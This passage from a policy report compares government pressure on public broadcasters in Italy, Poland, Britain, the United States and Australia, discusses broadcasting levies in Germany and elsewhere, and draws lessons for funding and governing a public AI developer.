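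Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni has promised a new law on Rai's governance before this parliament ends, according to il Giornale's *La riforma per “liberare” la Rai* (2026). The coalition's plan includes longer terms for Rai's leaders, which Domani's *Con la riforma Rai, Telemeloni è per sempre* argues would keep a friendly leadership in place after the next election. Long terms count as a protection in Hanretty's index of broadcasting law, but here they would first protect leaders the current government prefers.

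### Poland: capture and a disputed reversal

Poland's constitution makes the National Broadcasting Council responsible for protecting the public interest in broadcasting. Parliament and the president appoint its members for six years. The council used to choose the supervisory board of the public broadcaster, TVP.

After winning the 2015 election, the Law and Justice party bypassed the broadcasting council established by the constitution. Its first law ended the terms of TVP's managers and let the treasury minister name new ones. In 2016 a second law gave the power to appoint them to a new National Media Council, on which the governing party had a majority. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled that December that the broadcasting council could not be excluded in this way, but the new body kept its power.

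A journalists' association counted more than 200 journalists who left public media or lost their jobs. International election observers concluded that TVP had served as a campaign tool for the incumbent in the 2020 presidential election. From 2020 the state added about 2 billion złoty a year to TVP's licence fee income, so anyone who judged the broadcaster's independence by its finances would have seen no problem.

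Polish private television resisted better. TVN, which belonged to an American company, kept criticising the government, and in 2021 President Andrzej Duda vetoed a law that would have forced its owner to sell. *Media Capture and Its Contexts* (Dragomir and Aslama Horowitz, 2021) divides full media capture into four parts: control of the regulator, control of public media, the use of state money to influence other outlets, and the takeover of private media by the government's friends. It ranks Hungary among the most captured media systems in the world. Poland never got that far, largely because the takeover of private media failed.

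A coalition led by Donald Tusk took office in Poland in December 2023. The National Media Council, which appointed the managers of the public broadcaster TVP, had members whose terms ran to 2028, and President Duda, an ally of the previous government, could veto any law to replace them. The culture minister instead used the state's rights as TVP's owner to dismiss its managers. TVP's news channel went off the air, and opposition politicians occupied its buildings. A few days later Duda vetoed money for public media, and the minister responded by putting the public media companies into liquidation, a procedure for closing a business, though they continued to broadcast.

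The government argued that the managers owed their jobs to an unconstitutional law, and cited the tribunal's 2016 ruling. Its critics, who included human rights lawyers with no sympathy for the old TVP, replied that a minister should not be able to use company law to replace a broadcaster's leadership. In January 2024 the tribunal ruled against the liquidation, but the government no longer accepted its authority, because the previous parliament had appointed some of its judges improperly. The broadcasting council, still run by members chosen before the change of government, withheld licence fee money from the new managers.

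The dispute continues nearly three years later. Press.pl's *Nowa ustawa medialna pod koniec lipca na biurku prezydenta Karola Nawrockiego* reports that a member of the broadcasting council expected a law that would end the liquidation to reach the president in late July 2026. TVP was still in liquidation at the end of August, when President Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice backs, said the media should belong to the nation, not to a political party (*To ich koniec?*, 2026, in wPolityce.pl, which sympathises with the opposition).

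That month TVP's main news programme had aired a critical report on Nawrocki's first year in office. The politicians it presented as experts came from the governing camp, apart from one independent. WirtualneMedia.pl's *W TVP materiał o roku Nawrockiego* (2026) reported that the programme's head denied any bias. One news item can't show whether TVP is more balanced now than under the previous government, but it shows why the opposition doesn't think the change restored TVP's independence.

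In September both chambers of parliament rejected the broadcasting council's annual report, which would have ended its members' terms if President Nawrocki had agreed, but he refused (Mokrzanowska, 2026, *Nawrocki zablokował decyzję parlamentu*). The requirement for the president's agreement exists to stop a parliamentary majority from taking over the council, but it also makes it difficult for a later majority to undo an earlier takeover. A government that respects such rules may have to wait years for terms to expire, but breaking them gives its successor a precedent for doing the same.

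### United Kingdom: two quick deals

The BBC "must be independent" under its royal charter, which lasts about ten years. But ministers write the charter, set the licence fee and choose the chair. In *Written evidence (BFF0030)*, Mills, writing for a media reform campaign group, credits the licence fee with making every member of the audience equally important financially, but criticises the fee's lack of independence from government.

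In October 2010 the government and the BBC settled a funding deal within days, as part of a wider round of spending cuts. Ministers had wanted the BBC to pay for free television licences for people over 75, which cost the state more than £500 million a year. The BBC successfully resisted this, but accepted a licence fee frozen at £145.50 until 2017 and took over the cost of the World Service and most of the cost of the Welsh-language channel S4C, among other things. A freeze reduces the fee's real value without any minister having to announce a cut. If inflation is 3 percent, six missed annual increases reduce it by about 16 percent.

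In July 2015, another quick deal made the BBC responsible for the free licences. In exchange, the government agreed in principle to raise the licence fee with inflation. Paying for all the free licences would have taken nearly a fifth of the BBC's licence fee income, so in 2020 the BBC limited them to people who received a means-tested pension benefit. More than 3 million households lost theirs. Ministers publicly criticised the BBC for the decision, although their own deal had made it almost inevitable.

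The BBC's public income has fallen by almost 40 percent in real terms since 2010, according to Chivers (2026) in *At the Cliff-Edge*. The figure comes from an audience group that counted the money available for British services, so it reflects the new duties as well as the lower licence fee. Income from the fee fell by £1.3 billion in real terms, or about a quarter, between 2012/13 and 2023/24, according to Ofcom figures in *Public service media*, edited by Born and Lewis. The BBC cut local radio and about 1,000 hours of television.

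None of this proves that the BBC began to cover ministers more favourably. Chivers finds more direct influence in appointments. In 2021 the Conservative government made Richard Sharp, a major party donor, chair of the BBC. An anonymous BBC source described Sharp as "very client-friendly" and added that the BBC's biggest client was the government. The government also appointed Robbie Gibb, a former Conservative communications chief, to the board. A former BBC presenter accused Gibb of shaping the BBC's news output, but Gibb's defenders dispute this.

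Some limits on political pressure held. Sharp resigned in 2023 after an inquiry found that he had not disclosed conflicts of interest involving Boris Johnson, then prime minister. The culture secretary who froze the licence fee again in 2022 said the settlement would be the last of its kind, but the fee survived and now stands at £180. Many Labour and Conservative voters still trust the BBC, so attacking it openly is risky for either party.

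The BBC's present charter expires at the end of 2027. The government began its review with a consultation paper in December 2025 and took responses until March 2026. The review is slower and more public than the deals of 2010 and 2015, and it covers appointments as well as funding. But ministers still make the final decisions, so for two years the BBC has had to report on the people who will decide its future.

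### United States: the end of federal money

Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) in 1967 as a private non-profit between the government and local stations. The law forbids federal officials from controlling the corporation or the stations. Congress also approved CPB's funding two years in advance, so that a dispute over one budget could not immediately threaten programmes. Most of the money went to more than 1,500 local radio and television stations, many of which bought programmes from the national networks NPR and PBS.

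President Donald Trump accused NPR and PBS of left-wing bias. In April 2025 he tried to remove three board members of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), and in May he ordered it to stop funding both networks. CPB disputed his authority to do either. In July, Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion that it had already approved for CPB for the next two budget years. Advance funding protects a broadcaster only as long as the legislature doesn't cancel it, and in this case a narrow majority was enough to do so.

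CPB began to close within days, and its board voted in January 2026 to dissolve it. Its leaders said that an empty organisation would be open to further political attacks. PBS cut its budget by about a fifth. In December 2025 Arkansas's public television network voted to leave PBS because it could no longer afford the annual membership fees of about $2.5 million. By late 2026, stations had gone without federal grants for more than a year.

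The government's complaint was mainly about national news, but the cut did the most damage to small rural and tribal stations, which broadcast local weather warnings and programmes in Native languages. Some stations in remote parts of Alaska had received about 70 percent of their income from CPB, while many big-city stations had received less than 10 percent. To make up the loss, those Alaskan stations would have to more than triple their other income, while a station that lost 5 percent would need about 5 percent more from its donors, who usually include some wealthy people.

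Donations rose sharply, and foundations pledged nearly $37 million to an emergency fund for the most vulnerable stations, about 7 percent of what CPB had expected to receive in a single year. Private money helped NPR and PBS survive but could not replace CPB's funding across the whole system.

There is some evidence that the threat affected programmes before Congress acted. In April 2025 PBS broadcast a documentary about the cartoonist Art Spiegelman without a roughly 90-second scene about a comic that mocked Trump. The film-makers said they had to remove it and blamed the political climate. The New York station responsible said the images were in poor taste and might have troubled some local stations. Both explanations may be true, since fear of budget cuts can make editors quicker to judge material distasteful.

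When federal funding ended, the government lost most of its leverage over the stations. NPR and PBS are now less vulnerable to pressure from Congress than they were in 2024, but a fall in donations would hurt them more.

### Australia: mostly independent, with lapses

The Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) depends on an annual grant, which Hanretty's index scores as the weakest form of funding. Since 1989 governments have announced funding for several years at a time, but only by informal agreement. Its other protections are stronger. The law requires the board to maintain the ABC's independence, staff elect one director, and the board rather than a minister chooses the managing director.

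Matthew Ricketson and Patrick Mullins's chapter on Australia in Born and Lewis's collection describes political pressure through both funding and appointments. Conservative coalition governments cut agreed funding in 1996–97 and 2014–15. In 2019 another stopped raising the ABC's grant with inflation, which cost the broadcaster A$83.7 million over three years, or 2 to 3 percent of its grant. In Canada, by contrast, research found no link between the party in power and the public broadcaster's funding, even though parliament votes on it every year.

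In 2012, Australia introduced an expert panel to recommend members for the ABC's board. The coalition that came to power the following year put two avowed critics of the ABC on the three-person panel, then largely ignored its recommendations. The panel had recommended only one of the five directors appointed between 2015 and 2018, and the government bypassed the process when it chose a new chair in 2019.

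The best test came in 2018, when newspapers published emails soon after the board dismissed the managing director. In them, the chair had urged her to get rid of a journalist whom the government disliked. He appeared willing to trade the ABC's independence for better funding. He resigned within days, and the journalist kept her job. The managing director's refusal, the leak and the public reaction all mattered, and none of them depended on the rules for appointing the board, under which the chair had been appointed.

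The ABC remained the country's most-watched television broadcaster even as its budget shrank, and surveys show that public regard for its programmes has stayed high. The Labor government that took office in 2022 resumed using the panel and began announcing funding five years ahead. Ricketson and Mullins think that a government determined to undermine such protections probably can, and they consider public opinion a vital safeguard.

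However, the ABC has not always withstood pressure. In 2025 a court found that it had unlawfully dismissed the radio presenter Antoinette Lattouf because of her political opinions, after an organised campaign of complaints about her. The campaign came from members of the public rather than ministers, which suggests that a broadcaster can be fairly safe from its government and still give way to an organised group in its audience. The comparison with Poland also has limits, because no Australian government has tried to replace the ABC's whole leadership by law.

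### From newsrooms to model training

The governments in these cases chose managers, controlled budgets, gave broadcasters new duties or made threats. They rarely told journalists what to say, and left others to work out what would please them. Each method has a counterpart in AI, though some of the parallels are closer than others.

Political appointments are the form of pressure with the closest parallel in AI development. A minister who chose the head of a public AI developer would influence who writes the model specification and who decides which answers earn a high reward. This could work faster than it did at TVP, Poland's public broadcaster, where hundreds of journalists had to cooperate, resign or lose their jobs. A small tuning team could change the reward signal, and the change would reach every conversation. Undoing it might also be easier, because a new head could restore an older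 copy of the model in a day, whereas TVP could not rehire a whole newsroom so quickly. But restoring the model would not settle a dispute over who the lawful head was, which has been the harder problem in Poland.

With short funding cycles, a government would have the most influence over a developer just before a large training run, when the developer needs money and is deciding how the new model should behave. A broadcaster spends steadily and can make cheaper programmes after a cut, but frontier training requires a very large sum at once, and a developer that gets half of it may not be able to train a competitive model at all. The comparison is weaker for a model whose weights are public, because people can keep using it after the funding ends, whereas a public radio station without money stops broadcasting.

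Giving a broadcaster added duties corresponds to influencing an AI developer's choice of users and products. Suppose a public developer has a budget of 100 and spends 20 of it on independent testing and minority languages such as Welsh. The government then asks it to run an assistant for the tax office, at a cost of 15, without extra money. The developer will probably take most of that from the 20, because the model still has to run and ministers will notice if the tax assistant fails. Welsh speakers would be neglected without anyone having ordered it, and the developer would get the blame, as the BBC did over free licences.

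The British deal of 2010 shows how a threat can work without being carried out. Ministers dropped their demand about free licences, but the demand had made the rest of the deal look tolerable. A government could similarly threaten to cancel a developer's computing time and then settle for a change to the specification, and outsiders would see only the revised document. The Pentagon's threats against Anthropic became public because the company refused to comply. A developer that gives in has good reason to keep quiet, so the known cases probably overstate how often developers resist.

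Self-censorship could enter a model through many small decisions about training data and how answers are scored. Staff who expect trouble might remove examples that criticise a minister, or give higher scores to short and cautious answers on corruption. The model would then do roughly what Rai's news did in 2011, leaving out uncomfortable subjects without saying anything false. A motive would be hard to prove, because developers also have honest reasons to prefer caution, just as the New York station may have had an honest objection to the Spiegelman scene.

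The comparison is weakest on detection, because an assistant's answers are private and vary. De Angelis and Vecchiato could search an archive of everything both Italian companies broadcast, but normally only the developer has a record of a model's answers. Users who don't know that an answer has changed also have no reason to switch assistants, so switching might not protect them as it partly protected Italian viewers in 2001.

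Researchers could still test a public model before and after a change of government, using private models for comparison as the Italian study used Mediaset. But unrelated changes in training could also cause a difference, and the test would miss any bias that appears only when the assistant has information about who is asking.

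## How levies work in broadcasting and how one could fund model training

Germany limits politicians' power over public broadcasters' income more than most countries do, so its household broadcasting contribution is a natural starting point for designing a levy to fund AI.

### How Germany sets its household contribution

A German household pays a broadcasting levy of €18.36 a month, regardless of how many people live there or whether they own a television. Until 2013 the charge depended on owning a receiver. Businesses also pay, based on how many staff and vehicles they have. The money goes to the regional broadcasters that form the ARD network, the national television channel ZDF and the radio service Deutschlandradio. About 2 percent goes to the authorities that regulate private broadcasting.

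Germany's 16 states set the rate together by treaty. A ruling by the Federal Constitutional Court (2021) describes the procedure:

1. The broadcasters decide which programmes they need to fulfil their legal mandate, and submit the cost.
2. An independent commission, the KEF, checks whether the plans fall within the mandate and whether the broadcasters have calculated the costs economically. It may not judge whether a programme is a good idea. It then recommends a rate, usually for four years, and reviews it after two.
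3. The state governments and parliaments decide, starting from the KEF's figure. All 16 states have to agree.

The KEF has 16 members, one from each state. Hartung's *Die Qualität im Blick* lists five heads of state audit offices, three auditors, two business economists, two broadcasting lawyers, a historian, an engineer, a political scientist and a media scholar. For 2021 to 2024, the broadcasters' plans implied an increase in the levy of €1.74 a month, but the KEF recommended 86 cents.

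The court requires such a procedure because anyone who sets a broadcaster's budget can indirectly influence its programmes. An improper motive usually leaves no trace in the decision itself, so the court considers a ban on such motives insufficient and also requires the procedure to remove the opportunity to act on them. Legislators can still make media policy, for example by passing a general law that narrows the broadcasters' mandate, but they may not use the levy rate to get the same result. To depart from the KEF's figure, they need reasons that others can check, such as an unreasonable burden on households.

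### Saxony-Anhalt's refusal

By the end of 2020, 15 states had approved the 86-cent increase. In Saxony-Anhalt the three governing parties could not agree, and on 8 December the state's premier withdrew the bill. Because the treaty needed every state's approval, the withdrawal blocked the increase nationwide.

The broadcasters went to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in July 2021 that Saxony-Anhalt had violated the freedom of broadcasting. The state argued that it had sought structural reforms for years without success. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Successful constitutional complaints regarding the First Amended State Media Treaty* (2021) explains that a state may not pursue such reforms through the rate. The state had also cited the pandemic but had not shown how it changed the sums. The court put the increase into effect itself without backdating it to January, but told the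 states to take the broadcasters' losses into account next time.

The ruling deals with open refusal better than with earlier bargaining. In April 2020 the premier wrote to the broadcasters asking for a stronger presence in eastern Germany and a joint institution headquartered in Saxony-Anhalt. Within weeks, the ARD broadcasters replied that they had agreed to take part in a joint cultural service under MDR, the regional broadcaster for Saxony-Anhalt and two neighbouring states. They may have wanted this service anyway, but they needed the state's vote, and no court reviews a concession that both sides accept.

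### The present dispute

In February 2024 the KEF recommended €18.94 from January 2025, and this time several states refused. ARD and ZDF filed complaints that November. The court heard the case in June 2026. One question was whether the KEF may lower a recommendation it has already made, according to Jäckel's *Eine kleine Geschichte der Rundfunkjustiz* (2026). The court has since postponed its judgment for a second time, to the first quarter of 2027, according to SatelliFax's *Bericht* (2026). The 58-cent increase would bring in roughly €275 million a year, or about 3 percent of the contribution's income.

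Meanwhile the KEF (2026) has reduced its recommendation to €18.64 from January 2027, because it found more paying households than expected, higher interest income and more unspent money. Judging by its figures, the broadcasters delayed investment partly because the states did not approve the increase. The KEF had to count the unspent money as the broadcasters' own funds, which made the increase they needed look smaller, even though they will need that money later for the delayed investment. A state that withholds an increase can therefore create some of the evidence that the increase was unnecessary.

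In a note on the dispute, the KEF (2026) says that nobody has given verifiable reasons for departing from its figures. The states complained that the lower recommendation damaged trust in the procedure. A proposed reform would let limited increases take effect automatically unless enough states objected, but some states have blocked it.

A more basic threat again comes from Saxony-Anhalt, where the far-right AfD won the state election in September 2026. The first item in its 100-day programme is to terminate the broadcasting treaties, according to dpa-AFX's *Nach AfD-Wahlsieg* (2026). Böttner (2026), in *Später Sendeschluss*, argues that the AfD cannot do so this year, because the state parliament now has to approve a termination and the new government will miss a deadline for requesting that approval. The party could still try later. ntv's *AfD zielt in Sachsen-Anhalt auf den öffentlich-rechtlichen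 Rundfunk* (2026) reports that termination appears legally possible, with unclear consequences, but that the party's plan for a smaller, tax-funded broadcaster seems unlikely to be lawful.

The German procedure has therefore protected broadcasters' budgets fairly well from a single hostile state, but it is slow. The court took about seven months to settle the first case and will have taken more than two years to settle the second. A broadcaster can get through such a delay by postponing investment, but an AI developer that waited two years for its money would miss several generations of models.

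### British, Nordic and Spanish alternatives

The British licence fee is a flat charge of £180 a year, but only for households that watch live television or use the BBC's online player. Households can stop paying by giving these up, which provides some accountability but makes the income less stable as viewers move to streaming. In 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee estimated that the BBC loses more than £1 billion a year to evasion and to households that say they don't need a licence. Ministers set the rate, with no independent commission between them and the BBC, which made the hurried funding deals of 2010 and 2015 possible.

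Finland and Sweden charge individuals through the tax system and reserve the money for public media. Finns pay 2.5 percent of their income above a threshold, up to about €160 a year. This is fairer to people on low incomes than a flat charge like Germany's. The German contribution of €220 a year is 1.1 percent of a €20,000 income and 0.2 percent of a €100,000 income, though people on certain benefits can apply for an exemption. A tax is also hard to evade, but parliament controls the amount. In 2024, Finland's parties agreed to freeze the broadcaster's funding for three years.

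Spain charges companies to help fund its public broadcaster, RTVE. When it removed most advertising from RTVE in 2009, it made private free-to-air channels pay 3 percent of their revenue, pay-television companies 1.5 percent and telecoms operators 0.9 percent. The private channels could expect to win some of the advertising that RTVE gave up. The benefit to telecoms operators was less obvious, and they fought the charge for years. A 2022 law exempted them and extended the charge to streaming services.

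| Charge | Stability | Fairness | Exposure to politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| German household contribution | High, because nearly every household pays | Flat rate, with exemptions for people on certain benefits | States can delay an increase but must give valid reasons |
| British licence fee | Falling, because households can opt out | Flat rate, with few concessions | Ministers set the rate |
| Finnish broadcasting tax | High | Rises with income up to a cap | Parliament can freeze the amount |
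| Spanish company charge | Varies with company revenue | No household bill, though companies may pass on the cost | Companies lobby and sue, and the state often has to fill gaps |

A charge on companies is probably the easiest to introduce, because few voters notice it. That also makes it vulnerable later, because millions of viewers have little reason to defend it against the handful of companies with a strong reason to fight it.

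### Proposals for AI

The proposals most like public broadcasting would create a public AI developer, such as Chatham House's British AI Corporation. Its funding would pay for a model, or at least for the staff and computing to adapt one, under a public mandate. No country has set up such a body with its own levy. The nearest law may be California's SB 53 of 2025, which created a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The law provides no earmarked income, so the plan depends on the legislature approving the money.

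Hitzig's surcharge on business use, which would subsidise access for other people, is modelled on the American universal service fund. Telephone companies pay the fund a share of their revenue from interstate and international calls, and usually pass the charge on to customers. That share rose from about 6 percent in 2000 to more than 36 percent by late 2025, mainly because people made fewer such calls and the government did not extend the charge to broadband. The revenue subject to an AI levy on chatbot subscriptions could shrink in the same way if people came to use models mostly inside office software, search engines and phones.

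Other proposals would tax AI to compensate people for its effects. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in a 2025 interview with Axios that perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model could go to the government for redistribution. Computer scientists Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier proposed in *Politico* in 2023 that companies pay a tiny fee for every word or pixel their models produce, and that the government divide the money equally among residents. Neither idea has become law in the United States.

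Most EU countries add a copyright levy to products such as phones and blank discs, because people use them to copy music and films privately. Collecting societies pass the money to authors and performers. In *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023), the legal scholar Martin Senftleben proposed a similar levy on AI systems that produce literary and artistic work. In December 2025, India's government released a draft plan that would let developers train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, in return for royalties at a rate set by a government committee.

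| Proposal | What the money would buy | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Public AI corporation | A model with a public mandate | No country has one with its own levy |
| Surcharge on business use | Cheaper access to existing models | Law for American telephone service, not for AI |
| Tax on AI revenue or output | Payments to the public | Proposal |
| Copyright levy on AI | Payments to authors | Law for copying devices in most of the EU, proposal for AI |

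### Paying for training or for access

Only the first of these proposals changes who decides what a model learns to do. Suppose a levy raises €500 million a year. The government could spend it on €125 subscriptions for four million people. They would be better off, but a private developer would still write the specification and choose the reward signal, and would gain €500 million in revenue. If the money went to a public developer instead, people with a public mandate would make those decisions.

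An access subsidy does give the government some influence, because it makes poor users more profitable to serve. The government could also attach conditions, such as no advertising in subsidised accounts. But a developer that gets most of its revenue elsewhere can easily refuse the money if it dislikes the conditions, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon.

A public developer could also gain partial control for less money by spending the levy on tuning an open model that somebody else has trained. It would choose the specification and the reward signal, but not the text the model first learned from, and it would depend on other developers continuing to publish good models.

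### What a levy would raise

Germany's contribution gives an idea of what a broad household charge can bring in. At the end of 2025 there were 40,445,105 registered dwellings, according to the Beitragsservice's *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of the office that collects the money. At €18.36 a month, the full yield would be

40,445,105 × €18.36 × 12 ≈ €8.9 billion

About 5.9 percent of dwellings were exempt, and another 1 percent paid a third of the rate, which reduces the estimate to about €8.3 billion. Actual income was €8.72 billion, including payments from businesses, which more than make up for the households that do not pay. Every extra €1 a month would therefore raise about €475 million a year. Collection cost 2.19 percent of income.

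A charge on developers would have a smaller base. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) puts the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. A 1 percent charge on that revenue would raise $1 billion.

The cost of frontier training is harder to estimate, because companies' total costs include running models for customers. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $70 billion a year. Assuming that between a third and a half of this goes on research and training, the programme costs between $23 billion and $35 billion a year. The table uses $25 billion, near the lower end, and an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro.

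| Source of money | Yield per year | Share of a $25 billion programme |
|---|---|---|
| €1 a month from German households and businesses | $0.5 billion | 2% |
| 1% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue | $1 billion | 4% |
| 3% of the same revenue | $3 billion | 12% |
| The whole German broadcasting contribution | $10 billion | 40% |
| €5 a month from all 200 million or so EU households | $13.8 billion | 55% |

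To pay for the whole programme alone, Germany would have to charge each household about €46 a month on top of the broadcasting contribution, which no government is likely to try. If all EU households shared the cost, each would pay about €9 a month. To raise the same amount, a charge on OpenAI and Anthropic would have to take a quarter of their revenue.

These sums may overstate what a public developer needs. Much of a frontier budget goes to experiments rather than the final training run. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that this was already true of OpenAI in 2024. A developer willing to stay a year behind could copy published methods and avoid many failed experiments. It would also need less computing, since the cost of reaching a given level of ability has fallen quickly. But the table leaves out the cost of answering users' questions, which could exceed the cost of training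 for a popular assistant.

A country can normally tax only the sales made in its territory. If OpenAI and Anthropic made 5 percent of their sales in one country, a 1 percent charge there would raise $50 million. That would pay for testing, better data in small languages and perhaps the tuning of an open model, but not for frontier training. A charge on revenue has an advantage over a household charge because it rises with the industry. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, while Germany's household broadcasting charge has not changed since August 2021.

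### Could a commission set an AI budget?

A public AI developer could submit its plans to a commission like the KEF, and parliament could approve the result. Keeping decisions about the mandate separate from decisions about funding would work well for AI too. Parliament could pass a law requiring the model to serve minority languages, for example, but it could not cut the levy rate because the model had given an embarrassing answer about a minister. The court argued that improper motives seldom show in a budget decision, and that applies equally to AI.

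Costs would be much harder to forecast for AI training than for broadcasting. The KEF's two latest estimates of the broadcasters' costs for 2025 to 2028 are both about €42 billion and differ by only 0.9 percent, though they were made two years apart. Broadcasters have long contracts and predictable wages. Nobody can estimate the cost of competitive training four years ahead nearly that precisely, so an AI commission would probably have to set the rate every year or keep a large reserve. Annual decisions would give politicians more opportunities to interfere.

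An AI commission would also find it harder than the KEF to stay neutral. The KEF can check the cost of a drama series without deciding whether Germany needs it. An AI commission would have to decide whether the public developer needs a model as capable as the best private ones or whether one from a year earlier is enough, which is partly a judgement about what the model is for. One possible answer comes from Germany's Constitutional Court, which requires public broadcasters to have enough money to compete with private ones and adopt new technology. If the same principle applied to AI, households would have to pay more whenever OpenAI or Google decided to spend more.

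### Objections and replies

Many people resent paying for something they don't use. In Germany 3.65 million accounts for the broadcasting levy, or nearly 8 percent, were in arrears or enforcement at the end of 2025. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, called it counterproductive to charge well above the price of private streaming for a service that many people use only sporadically. Some of its members compete with public broadcasters, but the complaint is widespread and would be stronger for AI, since people can already use ChatGPT for free. The courts have generally ruled in favor of the levy. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Provisions on public broadcasting fees for primary residences* (2018) upheld most of the household contribution, though not the charge on second homes. heise online's *Broadcasting Contribution* reports that another federal court later ruled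 that only serious failures by the broadcasters over a long period could make the contribution unconstitutional.

A favourable ruling does not make people willing to pay, however, and the AfD won its election while promising to terminate the treaties. Supporters of a levy could reduce resentment by linking the charge to income, as Finland does, and by starting with a small one. But a small charge also makes it more likely that the model will be too weak to attract anyone, which people would also resent.

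A charge on AI companies avoids billing households but makes the public developer depend on its competitors for money. If the public model took a tenth of their customers, the developer's income would fall by about a tenth while it had more users to serve. The government would also lose revenue if it restricted a profitable but harmful product. With only two or three large payers, each could threaten to leave the country, or could challenge the charge in court as Spain's telecoms operators did. Foreign governments may also take the companies' side. In June 2025 Canada cancelled a tax on large technology companies after President Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it.

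Charging the businesses that buy AI services would be safer, because there are many of them and they cannot easily leave. The law could also cover models built into other software, which would keep the levy's base from shrinking as the universal service fund's has. But purchases are harder to define than a developer's revenue, and a business that runs an open model on its own computers might buy nothing that the levy covers.

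The objection with the most evidence behind it is that a public model would be weak. Apertus has not attracted many users, and a 1 percent charge would cover only a small part of a frontier programme. A levy can't change whose values models serve if people keep using other models. Supporters can reply that a tax office, a school or a library may prefer a model that it can inspect and that carries no advertising, even if it writes worse code. This is plausible for tasks that a model a year behind the frontier already does well, such as explaining a form. It is much less convincing for medical or legal questions, where a more capable model may give a safer answer.

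If a public model succeeded, people in other countries would want to use it without paying, and the developer would have to cover the computing for their answers. If 40 million households paid €5 a month and each foreign user cost €1 a month to serve, 20 million foreign users would take up 10 percent of the income. The developer could charge them or limit free use to people with a household account, but it would then have to check who its users are, which might deter some of them from asking private questions. It could instead publish the model's weights so that foreigners could run the model at their own expense. The levy payers would still have paid for the training, but that cost does not rise with the number of users, and they might accept it as they accept paying for published research.

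## How broadcasters and AI developers represent the public

Households that have to pay for a broadcaster or an AI model can reasonably ask whether it represents people like them. They may want a say in its rules, useful output, or a service they can trust, and getting one does not guarantee the others. A broadcaster can make excellent programmes for farmers without asking them what they want, or have a council full of farmers' delegates that approves programmes no farmer watches. Trust is the weakest evidence of good treatment, because people can trust something that misleads them, such as the hidden advertising that Tang and colleagues tested.

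### Germany's broadcasting councils

Germany's public broadcasters represent the public through councils. At the national broadcaster ZDF, the Television Council sets programme guidelines, checks that programmes follow them, approves the budget and elects the director general. A smaller administrative council supervises the business. State laws and treaties list the groups that may send members, including churches, trade unions, employers' associations, charities and sports bodies, as well as governments and parties.

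Nobody may give council members instructions. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 25 March 2014* (2014) describes them as advocates of the general public, not of the organisations that nominated them. A church's delegate, for example, should contribute experience of religious life but object if the programmes favour the church.

Before that judgment, politicians had a strong position at ZDF. The Television Council had 77 members, of whom 16 represented the states, three the federal government and 12 the political parties. The states' premiers also chose 25 members from lists that associations submitted, and appointed 16 more directly. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court calculated that members with links to the state held about 44 percent of the seats on the Television Council and 43 percent on the administrative council. Electing a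 director general took three-fifths of the Television Council, or 47 votes. Members without links to the state had only about 43 votes, so those with links could block any candidate by voting together.

In 2009, conservative politicians on ZDF's administrative council blocked a new contract for the broadcaster's editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender. The states of Rhineland-Palatinate and Hamburg later asked the court to review the rules.

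The court ruled that members who belong to the state or are close to it may hold at most one third of the seats. A limit just below 40 percent would have stopped these members from blocking an election, but the court also wanted to reduce the influence of "circles of friends", informal groups organized along party lines. It therefore required at least two independent members for every one with links to the state, in committees as well as full councils.

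A person counts towards the limit if they hold political decision-making power or compete for an office that carries it. Ministers, members of parliament, mayors and party delegates count, but judges and university representatives do not. The court allowed some politicians because they bring useful perspectives and are responsible for the public interest.

### Who the councils leave out

A council can formally meet the limit even when party members hold a larger share of its seats than the limit allows for politicians. In *Im öffentlichen Auftrag*, Stawowy (2025) examined the councils of all 12 German public broadcasters in 2024. By the court's definition, politicians held 26 percent of the 649 seats on the broadcasting councils, including deputies' seats. When Stawowy added party members sent by other organisations, the share rose to 42 percent. At ZDF, it rose from 32 to 60 percent.

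Only about 2 percent of German adults belong to a party, so the councils draw heavily on a small and politically active part of the population. The true share of party members on the councils may be higher than Stawowy found, because Stawowy could count only memberships that were visible online. However, party members do not necessarily follow their party's line, and people who join parties may also be more willing to sit on councils.

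The table compares some organisations' share of council seats with the size of the groups they represent. The figures for people with an immigrant background and people with disabilities come from Neue deutsche Medienmacher*innen (2023), a group that campaigns for diversity in the media.

| Organisations representing | Share of council seats | Approximate share of the public |
|---|---|---|
| People with an immigrant background | 2.6% | 25% of those who pay the broadcasting contribution |
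| Muslims and Alevis | 1.4% | 6.5% |
| People with disabilities | 1.7% | 10% |
| Older people | 0.5% | 22% are 65 or over |

Business associations have 12 percent of the seats and trade unions 10 percent. The national motoring club and a hunters' association each have one seat, the same number as tenants.

These figures exaggerate the gaps somewhat, because they count organisations rather than the people on the councils. Women's organisations hold only 1.7 percent of the seats, yet 47 percent of council members are women, up from 31 percent in 2013. A trade union's delegate may also be disabled or have immigrant parents. Still, a system that appoints members through associations tends to miss people who do not join any. The court recognised this problem and told legislators to rotate seats among smaller groups and include views that no organisation represents.

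Councils also have little contact with the audience. Stawowy cites a count by the public radio station Deutschlandfunk, which found that broadcasters or councils upheld five of the 708 formal complaints that viewers and listeners made in 2023. Many complaints may have been weak, and the council of one regional broadcaster, WDR, argues that even a complaint it rejects can lead to a critical discussion. But when less than 1 percent of complaints succeed, people will probably not feel that complaining gives them much of a say.

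### Whom broadcasters reach and who trusts them

British and Swedish surveys suggest that people across most of the political spectrum trust public broadcasters. In Born and Lewis's collection, Christian Christensen and Fredrik Stiernstedt cite research in which 57 percent of Swedes who called themselves clearly right-wing had high trust in Swedish Television, and 68 percent considered it very valuable. Trust was much lower among supporters of the far right. In British surveys, Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat voters trust the BBC more than they trust journalists in general, and trust is lowest among voters for more populist parties.

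Far-right voters in Sweden also trust other public institutions less than other voters do. Their distrust of the broadcaster may therefore reflect distrust of public institutions in general, unfair coverage, or both, and a survey of trust cannot separate these explanations.

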